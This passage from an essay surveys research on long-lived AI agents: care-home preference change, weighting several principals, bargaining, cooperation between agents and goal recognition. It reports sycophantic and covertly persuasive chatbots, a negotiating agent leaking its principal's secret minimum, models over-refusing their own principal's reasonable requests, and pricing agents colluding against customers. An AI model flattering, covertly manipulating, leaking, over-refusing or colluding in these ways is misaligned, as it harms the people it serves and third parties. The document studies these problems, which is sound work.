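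A care agent should leave treatment decisions to the people with authority to make them, but it would still have to choose between a resident's earlier and current preferences in everyday matters. Suppose a resident once wrote that she never wanted to spend her evenings in front of a television, and now, with dementia, watches it contentedly. It seems right to let her watch, since she enjoys it and staff can change the arrangement at any time. Letting her watch would be much harder to defend if the agent had taught her to like television because that was easier than taking her to the lounge.

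When a person's desires conflict, an agent can consider which desire the person wants to prevail. This test works best for addiction. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who wants the drug but also wants not to take it, and wants the desire not to take it to prevail. An agent that refuses to order the drug is acting on the desire she wants to prevail. But Frankfurt also describes an addict who has the same conflicting desires and no view about which should prevail, and an agent can't use the test to decide what to do for that person.

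It also doesn't settle what to do if the higher want changes. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that instruction. If she is merely tempted, the assistant should probably remind her of what she said. But if it has spent months soothing her worries about her health, it may have changed both her wants and her wants about them, so that she now sincerely wants to be someone who eats what she likes.

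A good argument also changes what people want. If the care agent explains that a resident's dizziness may come from drinking too little, and she starts asking for water, most people would call that help. An agent that served only her initial preferences would have no reason to act on the change, and one that was forbidden to change her preferences could not give the explanation. An agent that serves her informed wants handles this case well, because she has learned something true.

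It is hard to tell a good argument from an effective one. If the agent only checked whether she was pleased afterwards, it would approve the television as well as the water. Pettigrew suggests a stricter test, under which people who are steered should judge the result beneficial both before and after. That rules out the television, but also the choir, unless she agreed beforehand to try something she might come to like. So it helps to look at how the agent persuades as well as at the result. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures how often models use manipulative techniques separately from how much they change people's beliefs and behaviour.

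### Experiments on people who talk to AI

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that resembles the evening example, reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. With OpenAI's help, they had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Before and after, participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI, and whether they would choose to do so with a human. The share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

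The shift towards AI depended on what people talked about. Among those assigned to discuss personal topics, the share choosing AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, but among those assigned to other topics it barely changed, from 20.2% to 19.0%. The difference in outcomes remained after Shi and colleagues adjusted for the groups' different starting points. People whose chatbot more often validated their feelings also moved further towards AI, but this is only a correlation, and people who already liked confiding in the chatbot may have given it more feelings to validate.

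Flattery is a clearer example of the conflict between standards. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study that assigned 1,364 people to discuss personal matters with a sycophantic AI that affirmed their views, a neutral AI or a challenging one, or to have no AI conversations. People with the sycophantic AI felt more understood by it and rated the conversations as more helpful. By the end, they were almost as inclined to ask it for advice as close friends and family. But they were less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral AI, scoring 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale.

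When Ibrahim and colleagues let another 500 people try all three styles, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic AI. An agent that learned from ratings after each conversation would therefore learn to flatter, and the ratings would not show the harm to people's social lives. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) similarly warns that a user may rate a response well because it agrees with them, whether or not it is accurate or useful.

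These effects are small, and neither study shows that people withdrew from one another. Shi and colleagues asked about participants' preferences, not whom they actually turned to, and Ibrahim and colleagues found no drop in the time people spent with others. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) weakens the case against flattery in particular. Over three weeks, people with a sycophantic AI increasingly brought it subjective personal questions, but this trend did not differ significantly from those for people with balanced or challenging AIs.

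It is also unclear how long such changes last. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that, in a study of 53 people, a chatbot instructed to shift participants' moral judgements did so by discussing moral scenarios with them. The shift was larger two weeks later, and the participants did not notice the attempt. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), an experiment with 200 adults, found only a temporary shift in values, towards more personal concerns, after people talked through a dilemma with a chatbot. That chatbot acted as a thinking partner and was not instructed to persuade, which may explain the difference. None of these experiments lasted more than about a month, so they provide little evidence about an agent that spends years with someone.

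### Telling a change of mind from a passing answer

Some apparent changes in preference are noise. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), 404 people repeatedly chose which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney, in at least three sessions over up to two weeks. When shown the same pair again, they changed their answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. Some people seemed to settle on a simpler way of deciding, while others seemed to vary at random. Keswani and colleagues argue that an agent should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness or inattention, but that it cannot tell which is which from people's choices alone.

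Repeated requests are better evidence of a lasting change in preference than a single request. Suppose a resident who prefers company asks for television one evening in ten for no lasting reason. If each evening's request is independent of the others, three in a row would happen by chance only once in a thousand times. However, if the agent grants each request, the television may itself be changing her tastes, so the third request no longer shows what she would have wanted without it. The wording of a question can also affect the answer. Kanwal and Tran cite the finding that people favour a treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die.

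A care agent can partly address this by recording both the change in a preference and what it did beforehand. It can also keep offering what she used to like. If her taste for television is real, she loses 3 points out of 30 by her new preferences when she spends one evening in ten in the lounge, and she can always say no.

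## Reconciling the goals of several people and agents

Two people's preferences can conflict, just as one person's earlier and later preferences can. A care agent has dozens of principals, and it also deals with agents that work for other people. An agent that serves several people needs a way to weigh their interests, and agents with different principals need reasons to keep their agreements with each other.

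### Adding up what people want

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for another. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi showed how much follows from this modest requirement. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, restate his theorem for an agent that acts over time. If the principals have the same beliefs about what each policy would lead to, a Pareto-optimal agent maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities, the numbers that represent how good an outcome is for each of them:

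w₁U₁ + w₂U₂, where w₁ + w₂ = 1

Suppose two residents, Vera and Tom, share a care robot's free hour each afternoon. The robot can sort photographs with Vera (worth 10 to her and 0 to him), read to Tom (worth 0 to her and 10 to him), or play cards with both (worth 6 to each). With equal weights, cards score 6 and the other two options score 5. The robot plays cards as long as Vera's weight is between 0.4 and 0.6. Above 0.6 it sorts photographs every day, and below 0.4 it reads to Tom every day. It never puts on a television programme worth 3 to each of them, because both would rather play cards.

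The theorem does not determine the weights. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, points out that an agent can be Pareto optimal while ignoring one principal completely. Choosing the weights also means deciding how many of Vera's points equal one of Tom's, which is as hard to check as a comparison between one person's earlier and later selves.

Some decisions should not depend on a total. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) let the agent maximise a weighted sum only among permitted actions. One rule gives priority to whoever has more authority when requests conflict, and another limits who may see which information. Under such rules, the care agent could not read Vera's medical notes to Tom, even if his enjoyment of them would raise the total. Yang and colleagues add that authority should come from ownership, delegation or consent,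 because ranking people by seniority alone would reinforce existing inequalities of power.

### When the principals expect different things

Harsanyi's theorem fails when people's beliefs differ. In Critch and Russell's example, a robot is about to divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this bet, though neither cares about the colour.

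No fixed weights can produce the bet. If Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot halves the cake whatever its colour. Outside that range, it always gives the whole cake to the same person.

Critch derived the rule that replaces fixed weights, and Desai, Critch and Russell tested it in simulation in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018). Under this rule, the agent uses each principal's own beliefs to judge how well an action would serve that principal. It multiplies each principal's starting weight by the probability the principal assigned to everything the agent has since observed.

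Suppose Vera and Tom start with equal weights. Every morning, Vera puts the chance of rain at 0.9 and Tom puts it at 0.3. After three wet days, Vera's weight is

0.5 × 0.9³ / (0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.3³) = 0.729/0.756 = 27/28

Vera's weight was already 3/4 after the first wet day, which was enough for the robot to choose photographs over cards. If the fourth day is dry, her weight falls to 27/34, or about 0.79, because she gave a dry day a chance of only 0.1 and Tom gave it 0.7.

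The arithmetic is the same as for updating a belief on evidence, but the robot gives more weight to what Vera wants as well as trusting her forecasts. Both residents could have agreed to this beforehand. If the robot plans to sort photographs tomorrow if it is wet and read if it is dry, Vera expects 9 and Tom expects 7, while cards would give them only 6 each.

### Whether people would stand by the bet

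Over a long life, the weights can become extremely unequal. Suppose it rains on 60 of the next 100 days. Vera's and Tom's forecasts were both off by 30 percentage points, but each wet day multiplies the odds in Vera's favour by 3 and each dry day divides them by 7. Her weight ends up at about 1 in 150,000, so the robot in effect works for Tom alone. If they had revised their forecasts as the days passed, their beliefs would have converged and the weights would have settled, though not necessarily near one half.

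Markets can have the same effect. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) show that in any Pareto-optimal allocation, only people's beliefs and how much they value the future determine whose consumption vanishes in the long run.

Desai and colleagues looked at how this affects the principal who loses out, using an agent on a grid with two goal squares. The first principal wanted the agent to reach one square and believed that every move would succeed. The second wanted it to reach the other and believed that one move in five would go wrong. When every move did succeed, the agent first headed for the second principal's square, but changed course after eight moves. The second principal's expected reward then fell sharply. In a run with unreliable moves, the first move went wrong. The first principal had considered this impossible, so that principal's weight dropped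 to zero at once.

Desai and colleagues note that a principal who expects little more from the agent may be tempted to end the cooperation. Tom would have good reason to do so after three wet days, even though he accepted the terms. They were Pareto optimal given the beliefs he held at the time, but he has since learned that the deal will probably never benefit him.

The deal is also open to doubt from the start. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) argues that agreement has no moral force when people agree for conflicting reasons. Alice and Bob both want the cake bet, but only because at least one of them is wrong about the cake. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) turns this objection into a test. An exchange passes only if some single belief, held by everyone, would make them all want it. Alice wants the bet only if the chance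 of a red cake is above 2/3, and Bob only if it is below 1/3, so the bet fails.

The test still permits deals that share a risk. In one of their examples, a founder who thinks her company has a 90% chance of success sells half the profit to an investor who thinks the chance is 30%. The deal passes because both would want it at either probability. Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015) use a related standard in *A Case for Incomplete Markets* to describe when restrictions on financial markets are desirable.

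In a care home, shifting the weights seems clearly wrong, because the people who predict events worst may need the most help. A resident with dementia might expect her late husband every afternoon at four, and each time he didn't come, the agent would give her interests less weight. The agent can instead track whose forecasts to trust without changing the weights on people's interests. After three wet days, it would take an umbrella on Vera's advice and still play cards with both of them. Gilboa and colleagues describe an earlier theorem that supports this separation. It shows that a group can average its members' beliefs and utilities separately if it has to respect unanimity only where their beliefs agree.

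This means giving up a deal that both residents prefer in advance. Vera and Tom can accept that, but companies or states might refuse to share a system if they think its terms are worse for them than building their own. Critch worked on the problem partly to make shared ownership attractive enough to keep nations out of an arms race. If the parties are well informed and able to walk away, it may be reasonable to let the agent settle bets between them to secure their cooperation.

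### Bargains, vetoes and renegotiation

Bargaining theory starts from what each side would have without a deal. The Nash bargaining solution is the arrangement that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over that fallback. Suppose Vera and Tom are dividing ten hours of the robot's time each week, and each hour is worth 1 to either of them. Without a deal, neither gets the robot, but Vera's daughter would give her four hours of equally valuable help, while Tom has nobody. If Vera gets x hours, the product is (x − 4)(10 − x), which is largest when x is 7. Vera therefore gets seven hours and Tom gets three, and each gains 3 over the fallback.

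This may describe what two self-interested people would agree to, but it gives the lonelier resident less help. It also rewards bluffing, because Vera gets eight hours of the robot's time if she can convince it that her daughter would come for six. A home that wants to help those with the fewest alternatives should therefore set the fallback itself, for example by treating everyone as if they had no other help.

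Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, use the Nash product as one way to define an ideal agreement. Since an agent cannot convene everyone for every decision, they propose that it choose among methods that take less effort, such as following a rule or simulating the bargain. It should pick the method with the highest expected product of gains after subtracting a penalty for the resources the method uses. The care agent could follow a rule about whose turn it is with the newspaper, but a proposal to swap two residents' rooms would justify much more work.

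Levine and colleagues tested language models on 240 cases, such as whether to open an absent colleague's protected file without permission. In half of them, breaking a common rule would benefit everyone involved. Models that followed rules wrote little but often failed these hard cases. Models that simulated a bargain were almost always right but wrote the most. Models that first chose between the two methods came out in between. However, the researchers labelled the answers themselves, based on what an ideal bargain would produce. The experiment therefore shows that models can carry out the method, but not whether the people in the cases would have agreed. An agent that can easily reach the people affected should ask them.

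A simulated agreement is more useful for noticing when a rule no longer serves its purpose. Levine and colleagues imagine a town that bans noise after ten at night, where every neighbour has consented to a late New Year's party. An agent that understands the ban as a stand-in for the neighbours' agreement can recognise the party as an exception. A long-lived agent will meet many such cases as the people around it change.

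Vetoes give stronger protection, since nobody has to accept a loss for the sake of a higher total. But if each of 20 residents independently has a 90% chance of approving a proposal, all of them will approve only 12% of the time. Otherwise the existing arrangement stays in place, even if it is unfair. Vetoes seem best suited to matters that mainly concern one person, such as who enters her room.

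Renegotiation lets people escape terms that no longer fit, but it makes some bargains impossible. If Tom can reopen the deal after three wet days, Vera has no reason to accept the risk of a dry spell. For ordinary care, losing such bargains matters little, and a review every few months, or whenever a resident arrives or dies, would prevent a far worse loss. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that a society's regulation and democratic feedback take years or decades, while technology changes much faster. They also object to bargaining over rankings that leave out the reasons behind them. Two groups that rank free speech and content moderation differently could give each other reasons, but the rankings alone make their dispute look like a difference in taste.

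### Why people might mislead a shared agent

All these schemes depend on knowing what people want, and people who share an agent have a motive to misstate it. If Tom claims that reading is worth 20 to him, it scores 10 under equal weights, which is higher than the score for cards. He then gains 4 each afternoon and Vera loses 6.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies robots that learn people's preferences by watching what they do. It uses a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard to show that few methods give each person a best course of action regardless of what the others do. If people's demonstrations matter little compared with the robot's later actions, any such method that involves no chance must either limit the outcomes to two or let one person choose.

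Pretending at least has a drawback when people have to live with what they demonstrate. Suppose Tom loses 1 point on each afternoon he acts out a false preference, and gains 3 on each later afternoon if the robot believes him. After 30 afternoons of pretence, he needs ten afternoons of service to recover the points he lost. Lying is therefore more worthwhile when the robot stays for years. In a follow-up by Fickinger, Critch and Zhuang (2020), also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, people reveal their true preferences when they earn a large enough share of the reward through their own actions. This is a reason for the care home to let residents keep choosing and doing things for themselves after the trial month, rather than leaving everything to the robot.

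### How current models serve several people

Yang and colleagues tested 26 language models in simulated offices with explicit rules about authority and access. Conflicting requests made nearly all of them less accurate. Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out instructions correctly 86% of the time when users' requests were compatible and 62% when they conflicted. GLM-5.3, the best model overall, fell only from 94.2% to 91.2%.

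Models became worse at keeping secrets as requests continued. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of requests to 91.1 by the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 on privacy, but only 60.4 on helping people who were entitled to the information. The tests gave models the weights and rules, so they measured whether models could apply a settlement between principals, which is easier than finding one. Ten rounds is also short compared with years in a care home, where the same relative might ask about the same secret every Sunday. Having a system outside the model check who may see what would be safer than relying on the model's judgement each time.

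### Agents that work for different people

An agent that negotiates for someone has to help that person rather than simply help whoever it is talking to. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) gives the example of a woman asking $15,000 for her car who tells her agent to keep her $12,000 minimum secret. The agent reveals it when the buyer asks, then accepts $11,500.

Li and Shi tested 13 models on conversations of this kind. Nine failed their principal in fewer than 20% of runs, and three in more than half. Those three mostly refused reasonable requests from their own principal, such as summarising her own notes, and rarely leaked anything. Better prompts and extra training helped, but no version of a model got both leaks and refusals down to the lowest levels, because reducing one tended to increase the other.

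Even perfectly loyal agents can leave both of their principals worse off. Suppose two care homes share a minibus, and each week each home's agent reports how many trips its residents need. An agent that exaggerates takes trips from the other home, but if both exaggerate, the timetable breaks down. The payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma:

| First agent | Second agent is honest | Second agent exaggerates |
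|---|---|---|
| Is honest | 3 each | First gets 0, second gets 5 |
| Exaggerates | First gets 5, second gets 0 | 1 each |

In a single week, each agent does better by exaggerating whatever the other does, so both exaggerate and each gets 1. Repeated dealings can change this. Let δ be the weight an agent gives next week's payoff relative to this week's, taking into account the chance that the two will deal with each other again. If the agents care equally about both weeks but have a 10% chance of parting in between, δ is 0.9.

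Suppose each agent is honest until the other exaggerates, and exaggerates forever after. Staying honest is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ). Exaggerating brings 5 now and 1 in every later week, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Honesty is at least as good if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 1/2.

Endless retaliation is risky over a long life because one misread report would permanently ruin the arrangement. Under tit-for-tat, a milder rule, an agent begins honestly and then copies the other's last move. An agent that exaggerates once gains 2 that week and loses 3 the next while it makes amends, so tit-for-tat deters exaggeration only if agents value next week's payoffs at least 2/3 as much as this week's, a higher threshold than under endless retaliation.

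A long life helps because it makes another meeting likely. An agent that exists for one task has a δ of 0. A fixed retirement date also undermines honesty, because neither agent has a reason to be honest in the last week, which removes the reason in the week before, and so on back to the start. The agents also need to remember each other and notice cheating soon. If they discover exaggerated reports only in quarterly accounts, after 13 weeks, δ¹³ must be at least 1/2, so δ must be at least about 0.95. Records that both sides can check may therefore help as much as patience.

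### Limits of reciprocity

Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't ensure it. If both agents always exaggerate, neither gains by becoming honest alone, however long they live. Unequal bargains can also last. Suppose the first agent exaggerates every second week, the other always reports honestly, and any further cheating ends the arrangement. The first agent's home then averages 4 and the second's 1.5. If δ is at least 0.85, neither agent gains by breaking the pattern, because the second home would get only 1 once the arrangement ended. Something else has to select the fair outcome, such as an agreement between the homes' managers or Levine and colleagues' simulated bargain. An agent also needs the social skill to work out which pattern the other is following.

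Reciprocity also depends on knowing who the other party is. An agent that can change its name could take 5, disappear and return with a clean record. The others could refuse to cooperate with newcomers at first. If a newcomer gets 1 a week for two weeks and δ is 0.9, a cheat who changes names gains 2 now and later loses 2 × (0.9 + 0.81) = 3.42, so cheating leaves it worse off. But honest newcomers also get less during those weeks, including a trusted agent whose home has just moved it to a newer model. Attaching the record to the home would be better, because the home chose the agent and can't change its own identity so easily.

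Critch warns that standard models of an agent acting on a separate environment break down when others can copy or simulate the agent, and that copies may cooperate in unusual ways. If both homes run the same program on the same information, the two agents will make the same choice. They can get 3 each or 1 each, but neither can get 5 at the other's expense. They might then cooperate even if they meet only once.

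That would help with the minibus, but it would also harm anyone whom two agents could exploit together. Suppose two pharmacies' agents set the price of painkillers. High prices earn each pharmacy 3 a week, low prices earn each 1, and a pharmacy that undercuts the other earns 5 while the other earns 0. This is the same game, so the agents can keep prices high whenever δ is at least 1/2. The residents pay the higher prices but have no move in the game. A long life and a good memory help agents keep this kind of bargain, just as they help them keep an honest one.

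Making each agent loyal to its own principal doesn't solve this. As Edelman and colleagues observe, an AI system that does exactly what its organisation intends can still cause harm if the organisation's goals conflict with other people's. One remedy is to make the agents count that harm. If high prices cost residents 6 a week and each agent has to subtract half of this from its pharmacy's gain of 3, the result is 0. Low prices would give each pharmacy 1, so if they cause residents no loss, the agents no longer have a reason to keep prices high together.

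Somebody has to measure the loss and make the pharmacies accept the charge. They have little reason to accept it unless customers, regulators or other agents can penalize them. A simpler precaution is to replace pricing agents often and give the new ones no memory of past dealings with competitors. Unlike the care agent, which should remember for years how Tom likes his tea, a pricing agent has no need to remember which pharmacies undercut others last spring.

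## Social adeptness, or working out what others want and will do

Suppose the other care home's agent asks for six minibus trips this week instead of its usual three. It may be exaggerating, or three of its residents may have hospital appointments. An agent that retaliates against an honest request damages a good arrangement, while one that takes every request at face value encourages cheating. Telling the two cases apart takes social adeptness, the skill of inferring what others want, believe and will do, and acting accordingly.

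An adept agent may lack goodwill, meaning concern for how things turn out for others, and may ignore norms. A telephone swindler who hears that a care home resident is lonely and poses as her grandson is adept but has neither goodwill nor respect for norms. A volunteer who throws a noisy surprise party during the home's quiet hour, for a man who hates surprises, has only goodwill. *Creating Socially Adaptive Electronic Partners* (Van Riemsdijk, Jonker and Lesser, 2015) describes a system that only follows norms. It tracks a child's location and alerts a parent if the child leaves a set area. If the other parent comes home early and takes the child shopping, the system still sends the alert, causing needless alarm.

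Conformity can partly make up for a lack of adeptness. In *Beyond Goal-Rationality*, Barnes, Ekárt and Lewis simulated agents that shared an environment but had no model of one another. Those that acted like the rest of their population had steadier results than those that only pursued their own goals. Similarly, a robot that keeps left because everyone else does will bump into fewer people, even if it can't predict where they are going.

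Adept agents can often manage with a crude model of other people too. Dignum, Hofstede and Prada (2014) point out in *From Autistic to Social Agents* that a customer usually needs to know only what shopkeepers in general do. The care agent can treat an unfamiliar nurse this way, but it should know much more about a resident it has served for years.

### Reading a goal from someone's actions

Goal recognition means inferring what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. A common approach is inverse planning. A planner starts with a goal and looks for an efficient way to reach it, whereas a goal recogniser starts with part of a path and works out which goals it would be an efficient way to reach. In a version that *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) uses as a benchmark, a goal is likelier the fewer steps the path wastes compared with the best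 path to that goal:

P(goal | path) ∝ P(goal) × e^(−β × wasted steps)

P(goal) is how likely the goal was beforehand, and β is higher for people who usually act efficiently. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the agent divides each result by the sum of all the results to get probabilities.

Suppose a resident leaves her room, and the garden and the lounge are each ten steps away. After four steps, she is six from the garden and eight from the lounge. She has wasted no steps if she is going to the garden, because 4 + 6 = 10, but she has wasted two if she is going to the lounge, because 4 + 8 = 12. If the two goals were equally likely at the start and β is 1, the garden has a weight of 1 and the lounge has a weight of e^−2, or about 0.135. The probability that she is going to the garden is 1/1.135, or 88%, and the probability that she is going to the lounge is 12%.

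The estimate also depends on the other two terms. If she usually wanders and β is 0.2, the garden's probability falls to 60%. If β is 1 but she goes to the lounge nine afternoons in ten, the lounge is still slightly more likely, at 55%. A few steps later, when her path would have wasted four steps if she were going to the lounge, the garden's probability reaches 86%. An agent that has known her for years starts with better estimates of her habits, but it has to let new evidence outweigh them.

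*Imagination-Augmented Deep Learning for Goal Recognition* (2020) describes a version by Masters and Sardiña that needs only the starting point and the last observation. The resident is now four steps nearer the garden and two steps nearer the lounge than when she started. The difference is again two, so the agent gets the same probabilities without watching her whole route. An earlier version by Ramírez and Geffner also works for tasks that are not journeys. *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning* (2019) explains that it compares the most efficient plan that fits the observed actions with the most efficient plan that does not.

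Inverse planning can require a lot of computation, because the agent may have to plan a route to every possible goal each time it sees something new. The benchmark version also assumes that every goal remains reachable, so it cannot interpret the actions of someone who has made an irreversible mistake. Someone also has to supply the list of goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) instead lets the program propose goals from what it sees. For example, when a player building a word from lettered blocks puts "i" on top of "n", the program proposes "pink" and then checks whether later moves fit.

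Another method counts landmarks, which are actions that anyone pursuing a goal must take. If making tea has four landmarks and the agent has seen two of them, tea scores 2/4. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with four language models on standard planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. An answer counted as correct if the true goal was among those rated most likely.

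| Method | Correct after seeing 10% of actions | Correct after seeing all actions |
|---|---|---|
| Counting landmarks | 45% | 99% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 45% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3% | 25% |

GPT-OSS did best with little evidence, partly because it named about five goals per puzzle, while the landmark method named 1.3. GPT-4o hardly improved with more evidence, and Gusmão and colleagues conclude that it relied on general knowledge of which goals were likely. In a care home, a model like that might keep predicting that an old woman in the corridor wants to go to the lounge, even as she opens the garden door.

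The converse skill is legibility, or acting so that others can infer one's goal. Suppose Vera's and Tom's doors are on opposite sides at the far end of a corridor. If the care robot rolls down the middle, an onlooker cannot tell whom it is visiting. If it moves to Vera's side early, it might waste one step if it is going to Vera and three if it is going to Tom. The formula again gives 88% for Vera, so by wasting one step the robot lets her know to expect it. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) builds on the same kind of calculation, and it can model observers who miss some of the robot's actions by omitting those actions from the calculation.

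### Planning around what others will do

An agent that can predict what others will do can plan its own steps around theirs, which is called intention-aware scheduling. For example, if the medicines agent needs the lift at eight, the care agent can serve breakfast on the ground floor first. In *Intention-Aware Multiagent Scheduling*, Dann, Thangarajah and colleagues (2020) gave a scheduler a full list of another agent's goals and the plans it might use to reach them. Before each step, the scheduler simulated many ways both agents might continue and took the step with the best average score. It gained 1 point for each of its own goals that it completed. When the other agent completed a goal, the scheduler gained 1 point in the cooperative setting, gained nothing in the selfish setting and lost 1 point in the competitive setting.

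Each agent had six goals, and Dann and colleagues averaged the results over 100 randomly generated sets of tasks. The effect was clearest with a weak partner that chose at random which task to work on next. The table shows how many of its goals that partner completed.

| Setting | Alongside the intention-aware scheduler | Alongside a similar scheduler that ignored others |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 4.64 | 3.76 |
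| Selfish | 3.94 | 3.98 |
| Competitive | 3.00 | 3.85 |

The aware scheduler had no plans designed to wreck its partner's, so it could help or hinder its partner only by choosing which steps to take and when. In the selfish setting, it also completed more of its own goals than the unaware scheduler, but only about 0.1 to 0.3 more out of six. It still had an advantage in that setting when it could see only half of the other agent's tasks.

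Real agents rarely receive such a list. In *Multi-Agent Intention Progression with Black-Box Agents* (2021), Dann, Yao and colleagues extended the approach to partners whose programs are unknown. Two years later, they combined it with goal recognition in *Multi-Agent Intention Recognition and Progression*. The new scheduler received only a list of possible goals and worked out which ones its partner was pursuing, giving more weight to recent actions. They tested it in a simulated world where two agents collect wood, grass and iron to make things. It outscored an unaware scheduler in all 40 combinations of scenario and partner, by 0.79 points on average, and scored only 0.20 points less than a scheduler that knew its partner's goals.

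The scheduler did not have to guess its partner's goal exactly. In one scenario, its list of possible goals omitted the partner's real goal, making a stick, but included making a plank. Both need wood, so the scheduler could still foresee a shortage. This is encouraging for agents in a care home, where nobody could list every goal a resident might have, although a wrong guess there would sometimes do more harm.

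The experiments also suggest that fixed routines make residents predictable, and therefore easy both to help and to exploit. A simple partner that ignored everyone else was easy to assist and achieved the best joint score in one cooperative scenario. In one competitive scenario, however, its net score was 2.30 against a copy of itself and −0.09 against the scheduler that knew its goals.

### How dealings with others change an agent's goals

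Scheduling takes each agent's goals as given, but people often leave a conversation wanting something different. De Giacomo and Lespérance (2020), in *Goal Formation through Interaction in the Situation Calculus*, model this with a theory that psychiatrists developed for family therapy. In their example, Fred would like to watch a film or play cards, and Barney suggests a film or tea in the garden. The only other option is to go out. The options fall into four regions: those both want (the film), those only Fred wants (cards), those only Barney wants (tea), and those neither mentioned (going out). After the conversation, Fred may accept or reject each region, which gives 2⁴ = 16 "relational styles". Six of them are:

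| Fred's style | What Fred is willing to do afterwards |
|---|---|
| Keeps only what both want | Film |
| Keeps his own wishes | Film or cards |
| Replaces his wishes with Barney's | Film or tea |
| Accepts both sets of wishes | Film, cards or tea |
| Rejects whatever Barney suggests | Cards or going out |
| Rejects everything either of them suggested | Going out |

Ordinary assistants follow the third style, and agents that refuse orders follow the second. De Giacomo and Lespérance want agents that can be companions or characters in games to have the whole range of styles, including ones that seem irrational or creative. They describe how people behave but don't recommend styles for particular situations.

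The styles have different effects when two agents deal with each other repeatedly. If both keep only the wishes they share, they settle on the film at once, but with no overlap they would end up with nothing to do. If both always keep their own wishes, they never get closer to agreeing. If each replaces its wishes with the other's at the same time, they swap wishes every time they talk and never agree. Pure deference is therefore a poor way for two agents to coordinate, even though each is as accommodating as it can be.

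A long-lived agent would need different styles for different people and subjects. The care agent could adopt a resident's wishes about how to spend the afternoon, but it should keep its own goal when a visitor suggests giving peanut cake to someone with an allergy. In the formal theory, an agent ranks its goals, works down the list, and pursues each one that is possible and compatible with those above it. If avoiding allergens is at the top, a visitor's suggestion further down cannot displace it. The theory does not set the ranking, so a designer or the home's staff would have to.

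### Partners that adapt to a person's social circle

One more rule could fix the false alarm about the shopping trip, but van Riemsdijk and colleagues argue that developers could never write enough rules. One parent may want the system to hide a trip from the other to protect a birthday surprise. A person with dementia may be safe outside alone this year but not next year. The researchers propose a "socially adaptive electronic partner", which belongs to one person but stores its rules in a form that relatives and carers with the right permissions can change.

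Such a partner would also store the reason for each rule. If the rule about leaving the area exists to keep the child safe, and the child is with a trusted adult, the partner can decide not to send the alert. Before accepting a new rule, it would check whether it could comply, and warn people if it could not. For example, a system with an unreliable connection should not promise to report every fall immediately. The partner should also look for likely violations early, while there is more time to prevent them.

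Adapting could also unsettle users. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues cite experience with office assistants whose behaviour improved through learning but varied from day to day. They suggest that a partner might learn rules about convenience by observation, while people state rules about safety explicitly. The proposal was a research agenda, and in 2015 no software could understand why a birthday surprise matters. Language models have made that much easier. The family and the home still have to decide which relatives may change which rules.

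### Tests with partly conflicting interests

In a mixed-motive setting, people or agents have some interests in common and others that conflict, as the two homes sharing a minibus do. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2024 Concordia contest, in which 25 teams entered language-model agents to be tested in such settings. The five kinds of story included merchants haggling, friends choosing a pub, and workers deciding whether to strike. The organisers tested the agents on unfamiliar scenarios with unfamiliar partners. In some runs, most of the characters were copies of the agent under test, which showed whether its cooperation could survive a few uncooperative characters. In others, the agent was in the minority and had to fit in with the rest.

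The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five agents clearly beat a simple "rational" baseline. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required skills such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion. All the teams had to use Gemma 2 9B, a small model that is now very dated, so the scores are weak evidence of how well current agents would do. The design is more useful, because a long-lived agent will keep meeting people it was not tested with.

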